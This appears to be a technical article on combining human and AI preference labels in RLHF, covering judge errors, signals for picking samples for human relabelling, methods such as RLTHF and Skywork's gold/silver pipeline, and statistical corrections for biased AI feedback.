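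### Human errors and difficult samples

Human labels contain systematic errors too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who share working conditions and exposure to the same material can shift their judgements in the same direction, and it proposes a method for auditing such effects. In its hypothetical example, which is not a measured result, a preference probability moves from 0.50 to 0.53. The reward model learns this small shift, and training the policy can make it more visible. People's shared taste for longer answers is a better-documented example of systematic error.

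Some labeling errors therefore remain harmful even when people do the labeling. Hiring people does help when they make different mistakes, because a second or third annotator can then correct the first. Repeated runs of one AI judge rarely correct its mistakes in this way.

Some samples may be too difficult for a model to learn from, even with correct labels. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by training models with DPO on half of a dataset and calculating the loss on the other half. A high loss means the trained model still favours the rejected answer, or barely favours the chosen one. This measure of difficulty was fairly stable. Across 40 training runs with four models and different subsets of the data, the models learned to prefer the chosen answers in 300 test samples in much the same order.

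Training on the difficult samples lowered the win rates of four models by 9.4% on the UltraFeedback dataset. A model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, while one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult samples exceed the capacity of smaller models.

They also considered whether the difficult samples had wrong labels. When they reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of a smaller dataset, performance still declined. This rules out nearly all of those labels being wrong, but not a large minority. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would make 70% wrong, and training would hardly improve. GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, so it may well have mislabelled some of the difficult samples. Without careful human labels on the same samples for comparison, the study can't separate difficulty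 from systematic labelling errors.

The win rates in these experiments came from a reward model and covered general requests. A company that trains a model on its own compliance rules could discard the samples it most needs if it drops those with the highest loss, because samples that follow an unfamiliar rule will have a high loss for a model that has learned the usual one. Dropping a sample makes more sense when careful annotators can't agree on its label, or when a model still can't learn the distinction from labels that people have checked.

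## Spending human labels where AI labels fail

People can correct an AI judge's mistakes only if they see the samples it mislabeled, so a developer has to guess which AI labels are wrong before having human labels to compare them with.

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 samples and gets 2,000 wrong, and the developer can afford to have humans label 1,000 of the samples, all correctly. The benefit depends on how many of the judge's mistakes are among those 1,000.

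| How the developer picks 1,000 samples | Wrong AI labels among them | Label accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 200 | 82% |
| With a weak signal | 300 | 83% |
| With a strong signal | 600 | 86% |
| With perfect knowledge | 1,000 | 90% |

Random selection would need 3,000 human labels to match the strong signal.

### Signals that a label may be wrong

The easiest signal to collect is the judge's own confidence, since its probabilities come with every label. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models that chose which of two passages better answered a search query. On one set of queries, Google's Gemma 3 4B gave its choice an average probability of 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. Across all four models and two sets of queries, the averages for right and wrong choices never differed by more than 0.03.

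Those averages cover only pairs on which the model gave the same verdict in both orders. Swapping the passages changed the verdict on another 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model and queries. In about three quarters of these contradictions, the model was more than 95% confident both times. A developer will catch the contradictions by running both orders but will miss most of them by checking only the model's confidence.

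The averages alone don't establish Yu and colleagues' conclusion that confidence is not a useful sign of reliability, because choosing samples for people to label requires only a ranking. A probability of 0.964 leaves 3.6% for the other answer, compared with 2.1% for 0.979. If a difference of that size were consistent, confidence could still rank samples well.

A better test of a model's confidence is how often it is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this on questions about facts, reasoning, deception and unsafe actions. Self-reported confidence scored 0.73 for Claude Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Confidence therefore helps identify wrong answers, but a developer who used it to choose samples for human labeling would still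 pay to label many that the AI had already labeled correctly.

Another signal is disagreement among judges. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals on the same data, synthetic preferences for fictional people with detailed profiles. A small model, Qwen3 4B, predicted which of two answers each person would prefer. Each method then selected 20% of the samples, where the true preferences replaced the model's predictions. Each method's score was 100% minus the average squared error of the resulting labels. The table shows the results for the African profiles.

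| Samples that got true labels | Score | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0% |
| A random choice | 85.5% | 25% |
| Those on which the small model was least certain | 86.8% | 33% |
| Those on which three larger models disagreed most | 87.4% | 37% |
| Those with the highest expected error | 90.4% | 57% |
| Those with the largest actual errors | 96.8% | 100% |

The methods ranked in the same order for the Asian, North American and European profiles. The best one compares the judge with the larger models instead of comparing the larger models with each other. If the judge gives answer A probability p and the larger models give it an average probability m, then

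expected error = m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p².

| Judge's probability for A (p) | Larger models' average (m) | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

In the first row, the judge is confident but the larger models contradict it. A method based on the judge's uncertainty would rank this sample below the one in the third row, where the judge is undecided. Confident mistakes also do the most harm in training, so they are good samples for people to label.

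This method requires models stronger than the judge. A developer who has them could use them as the judge instead, but would then need another way to find their mistakes. Synthetic preferences may also be easier for models to predict than real people's preferences.

Another signal comes from training a reward model on the AI labels and computing its *margin* on each sample, which is the reward of the answer the judge chose minus the reward of the answer it rejected. A large positive margin means that the label fits the pattern in the other labels. A margin near zero means that the reward model gives the two answers similar rewards, and a negative margin means that it gives the rejected answer a higher reward.

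Margins are good for finding a judge's occasional mistakes, but not its consistent ones. In the earlier example of a judge that was usually wrong on tax questions, the wrong labels would get positive margins and the correct ones negative margins. A developer who sent the samples with negative margins to human annotators would be asking them to check labels that were already correct.

| Signal | Samples it tends to find | Samples it tends to miss |
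|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Near-ties, human-split samples | Confident mistakes |
| A verdict that changes with answer order | Close pairs decided by position | Mistakes the judge makes in both orders |
| Disagreement among judges | Human-split samples, and judge-hard or hard-to-verify samples that some judges get right | Mistakes that all the judges share |
| Low or negative margin | Near-ties, labels that contradict the judge's usual pattern | Mistakes the judge makes consistently |

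Several of these signals also pick out samples on which people disagree. One more human label helps little there, since the next person might choose the other answer. It helps most on samples that are hard for the AI judge but not for people.

None of the signals reveals a mistake that every available judge makes confidently, and such mistakes are common enough to limit what panels of judges can do. To find them, a developer needs people to label randomly chosen samples. If all judges fail on a type of question that makes up 2% of the data, 500 randomly chosen samples will include about ten examples, which is enough to notice the problem and look for similar samples.

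### How RLTHF selects samples

RLTHF, the method that Xu and colleagues developed at Microsoft, uses reward margins. It works in rounds:

1. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, labels every sample from a short description of the task and the user's criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. The method calculates the margin on every sample and ranks the samples from the highest margin to the lowest.
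4. It finds two points where the ranked margins change sharply. Labels above the upper point, the *elbow*, are probably right. Labels below the lower point, the *knee*, are much more likely to be wrong.
5. It finds the *reflection point*, where the margin is as far below zero as the elbow's is above it. If the elbow is at 3, the reflection point is at −3. The method reverses all labels with margins below −3 without asking anyone, on the theory that these labels contradict the strongest patterns in the data.
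6. People label the samples next to the reflection point.
7. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look reliable. The method leaves out AI labels near the knee, discarding many in early rounds and fewer later. It then ranks all samples again and returns to step 4.

Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on two datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF) and the Reddit summaries (TL;DR). They ran it on a random quarter of each dataset, and each round added human labels for another 4% of that quarter. They took these labels from the datasets rather than collecting new ones. The final reward model then labelled the whole dataset.

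Using human labels for 6% of the full HH-RLHF dataset (about 9,700 samples) raised accuracy on separate test samples from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6%. On the summaries, using human labels for 7% (about 6,500 samples) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Training another reward model on the relabelled full datasets raised accuracy again, to 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on the summaries.

The method also worked with a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, which started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points behind on the summaries. After humans labeled 10% of the data, the difference had almost disappeared on both.

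To see which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed some of them and ran five rounds, starting from GPT-4o mini's labels.

| Test accuracy | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| After five rounds without human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| After five rounds without repeating human labels or discarding doubtful AI labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| After five rounds of the full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

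Without human labels, five rounds of ranking, reversing and filtering produced almost no improvement. A reward model trained on a judge's labels evidently can't identify the judge's systematic errors on its own.

The third row casts doubt on how much the choice of samples contributed, because human labels on the targeted samples gained only about a point there. In the main experiment, the same number of human labels on randomly chosen HH-RLHF samples gained about as much. Xu and colleagues describe that baseline as mixing the human labels with the AI ones, without repeating or discarding any. A fair comparison would give randomly chosen samples the same treatment as targeted ones. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the large advantage over random selection comes mostly from giving human labels more weight and removing bad AI labels.

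### How 6% of the labels can add 15 points

Human labels on 6% of the samples can directly correct at most 6% of the AI labels, but accuracy on HH-RLHF rose by 14.9 points. Most of the gain must therefore come from the reward model generalising from the corrected samples to others.

All the human labels, 6% of the data, fell within one quarter of it and covered 24% of that quarter, so this generalisation is less surprising than the 6% figure suggests. If GPT-4o was wrong on about 25% of the samples in that quarter, as it was on the test set, well-chosen human labels could have corrected nearly all of its mistakes there. The reward model would then have learned from about 40,000 mostly correct labels and applied the pattern to the rest, as reward models normally do.

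Xu and colleagues compared RLTHF with AI labels alone, AI labels plus random human labels, and a fully human-labelled dataset. They did not compare it with a reward model trained only on the same 9,700 human labels. Such a model might have done well, especially since the labels in this experiment were unusually easy to learn.

### What counted as a human label

RLTHF's reported accuracies, 88.0% and then 89.6% after relabelling, are too high for ordinary human labels. People agreed on 73% to 77% of the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues examined, so even a model that always picked the majority answer would match one person's label at most 84% to 87% of the time.

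According to the appendix to their paper, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels before the experiments and reversed every label it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those for the summaries. They then treated the resulting labels as correct in every experiment.

The "human" labels therefore matched a reward model's choice on every training sample, so RLTHF had to reproduce that model's preferences. This is much easier than predicting what people will choose, because a reward model applies the same learned pattern everywhere, while people are inconsistent and disagree with each other. The reversed labels also included many of the samples that matter most here, where a person preferred an answer for a reason the reward model couldn't learn.

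Xu and colleagues defend the change on the grounds that public preference data contain many errors, which would unfairly penalise a method that concentrates on difficult samples. Revel and colleagues' findings on HH-RLHF partly support this, since many of the pairs on which their reward model and people differed were hard to tell apart. But reversing every label that conflicts with the reward model does more than correct mistakes, because it also makes arbitrary choices consistent and overrules people who were right.

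The result may still be relevant to a company with a consistent rule that a general-purpose judge doesn't already apply. A model could learn labels that follow such a rule, as it did here. The result is much weaker evidence that human labels on 6% of samples can reproduce the varied preferences of a crowd.

The researchers also used the labels to train a 3-billion-parameter policy with DPO. The table shows how often its answers beat the starting model's on 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

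| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o's labels and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF's labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as people gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |

On both datasets, RLTHF did better than training on the full set of human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its cleaner training data. But the advantage is only 2 or 3 points, and much of it could be due to chance.

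Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all of these comparisons. The researchers chose it instead of a GPT model to limit self-preference, but it may still make some of the same mistakes as GPT-4o about what people want. Shared mistakes can't fully explain RLTHF's advantage, since the policy trained only on GPT-4o's labels did worst. But Claude also scored that policy close to the one trained on people's original labels, with gaps of 1.8 points on HH-RLHF and 0.2 on the summaries. Only human ratings could show whether training on the original labels improved the policy little more than training on GPT-4o's did, or whether Claude couldn't recognise the improvement.

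### Choosing labels for their effect on training

A wrong label isn't always worth correcting. The reward model may learn the right preference from similar samples anyway, or the sample may be so unusual that the correction helps with nothing else. HyPER, introduced in *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2025), therefore predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels. It then uses the mixture with the best predicted performance to decide which samples people label and which an AI judge labels. HyPER could leave a wrong AI label in place if correcting it wouldn't improve predicted performance, so the performance measure needs to cover the preferences the developer cares about.

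Ding and colleagues also trained policies with DPO, using true labels for 20% of the samples and the small model's predictions for the rest. They then measured how well the policies predicted preferences. When they used expected error to choose which samples got true labels, the policies achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a fully correct dataset would have brought, compared with only 40% to 49% when they used the small model's uncertainty.

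Thirteen people then ranked answers from four of the policies by how well they suited a person's profile. On average, they ranked the policy trained with 20% true labels about as highly as the one trained on all true labels, though the latter came first more often, 38% of the time compared with 27%. The comparison covered only 96 cases.

Ding and colleagues' method can also favour a chosen group, or people whose preferences the judge predicts badly. When they doubled the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of the profiles, that group received more than a third of the human labels. Its label quality rose by 9 to 10 points, while average quality across all profiles fell. Allocating human labels to correct the most errors overall can therefore leave some people's preferences poorly represented.

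### Using human labels to guide the judge

A human label can also improve AI labels on similar samples. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used this approach to build a dataset of 40 million preference pairs at Skywork AI (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). People carefully checked a small set of "gold" labels, and language models produced a much larger set of "silver" ones.

In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and used it to predict the gold ones. They then searched a pool of unchecked pairs for ones similar to those the model predicted wrongly or with low confidence. If the model gave the human-preferred answer in a pair a probability p of 50% or less, they retrieved eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which meant three pairs when p was 70% and one when it was 95%.

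Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar gold examples in the prompt. Solved examples had rarely helped the judge in Lee and colleagues' early tests, but those examples were not chosen to resemble each sample.

Because this method uses human labels to find weak spots, it can detect mistakes that all the AI judges make, but only if the gold set contains an example. The set therefore has to cover many kinds of samples.

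Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method in the first round by measuring a reward model's average score on several benchmarks. Filtering new data with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Adding retrieved gold examples to the language models' prompts raised it by 0.9 points compared with using the same models without them. Human examples therefore made the AI labels more useful, but direct human checking helped more.

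How people did the checking also mattered. The starting score in this test was 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also a strict procedure, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

Each row used different samples, and reward models trained on these three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before any checking. The 0.4-point gain from the simplest kind of checking could therefore be chance. Developers may gain little by paying people to glance at difficult samples, particularly when the right answer takes work to verify.

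### Keeping human judgement independent

AI tools can also lead people to repeat the judge's mistakes. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. When the raters worked alone, the most common answer among three of them was correct on 62.5% of questions, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so always picking the better of the two answers would have been correct on 78.0%.

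In one version of the task, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short argument. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet had got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the others. The study did not assign people to conditions in a way that proves cause and effect, but the pattern suggests a risk for targeted labelling. If the signal used to choose samples works, people will mostly see samples the AI gets wrong, where its suggestions do the most harm.

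Liu and colleagues' annotators may have avoided this problem because they had to check factual claims with a search engine, test code by having it run, and make the final decision themselves. Searching and running code provide evidence about an answer, whereas Sonnet's candidates mainly supplied opinions.

Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were more correlated with each other (0.60) than people's errors were with a model's (0.41), but this difference was hard to use. Shi and colleagues tested 260 setups for automatically choosing between the human and AI answers, mostly based on confidence. Even with the best rule for each setup, picked after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

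The raters were no more accurate than the models on these questions, which had correct answers. Preference labelling is easier in one respect, because if the aim is to learn what certain people prefer, their labels are right by definition. But on specialist questions, a developer who sends the judge's low-confidence samples to ordinary crowd workers may replace as many right labels as wrong ones.

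### Correcting for the judge's errors statistically

A developer can also leave individual AI labels alone and correct the training loss for their overall bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* does this for DPO. It needs a large set of AI labels and a smaller set of samples with both an AI and a human label:

corrected loss = loss on the large set of AI labels − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, both on the smaller set).

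Suppose a policy's loss is 0.50 on the large set. On the smaller set, its loss is 0.48 with the AI labels and 0.60 with the human ones, so the policy fits the judge's preferences better than people's. The corrected loss is 0.50 − (0.48 − 0.60) = 0.62. Training on the corrected loss no longer rewards the policy for learning what only the judge prefers.

The smaller set has to represent the whole dataset. If people label only the samples that look mislabeled, the judge will seem worse than it is and the correction will overshoot, unless the calculation accounts for how the developer chose those samples. Labels collected by a method such as RLTHF therefore can't be used in this formula without that adjustment.

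In the main experiments, the researchers created "AI" labels by reversing 40% of the correct labels at random, then restored the correct labels on 20% of the samples. In a more realistic test, a small Qwen model supplied the AI labels and a larger one supplied the "human" labels. The table shows how often AI judges preferred the trained policies' answers to the datasets' reference answers.

| Task and source of the wrong labels | Without correction | With correction | All labels correct |
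|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random reversals | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random reversals | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, a weaker model's mistakes | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

On dialogue, the correction recovered 92% of the lost performance when the errors were random and 60% when they came from a weaker model. The two tests differed in other details, but random errors are easier to correct than errors concentrated in one subject. Correcting concentrated errors requires enough human labels on that subject.

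In theory, the error that comes from having few human labels grows with the square root of

(rate at which the judge and people disagree) / (number of human labels).

A judge that disagrees with people half as often therefore needs half as many human labels for the same precision.

Correcting a known bias is riskier without human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested a correction meant to remove the effect of length from judges' choices on Nectar, a dataset with seven answers per prompt, ranked by GPT-4. With the correction, the method found 52% of GPT-4's top two answers, down from 58%, because GPT-4's ranking also favoured longer answers. The correction helped on LLMBar, where length was irrelevant to the human label. To know which case applies, a developer needs some labels from the source the judge is meant to match.

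### How many human labels a judge can save

A similar correction can estimate how well a model performs on average, by combining many AI verdicts with a few human ones. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* calculates how much this can help. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the AI verdicts multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

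If AI verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 with human labels, adding them makes 100 human labels worth at most 133. That maximum rises to 196 at a correlation of 0.7 and 526 at 0.9. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the squared correlation can't exceed one half, so AI verdicts can at most double the effective number of human labels, however many verdicts the developer collects.

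A judge's high agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that it reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge ignores the answers and marks a random 90% as correct. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time by chance and even gets the model's average score right. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the true ones, so they save no human labels.

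In practice the savings are often smaller than the limit. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two for every model tested. The paper also cites earlier studies in which AI verdicts rarely increased the value of human labels by more than 50%.

Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight. The same mathematics applies when crowd workers' labels are used in place of experts' labels, so crowd labels can be as limited as AI labels.

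The limit is consistent with RLTHF's much larger reduction in human labelling because the two concern different tasks. The proof applies to unbiased estimates of a model's average score, where a human label on one question gives no specific information about the next. In training, a reward model can generalise from one corrected sample to many similar ones, so a few labels can have a much larger effect.
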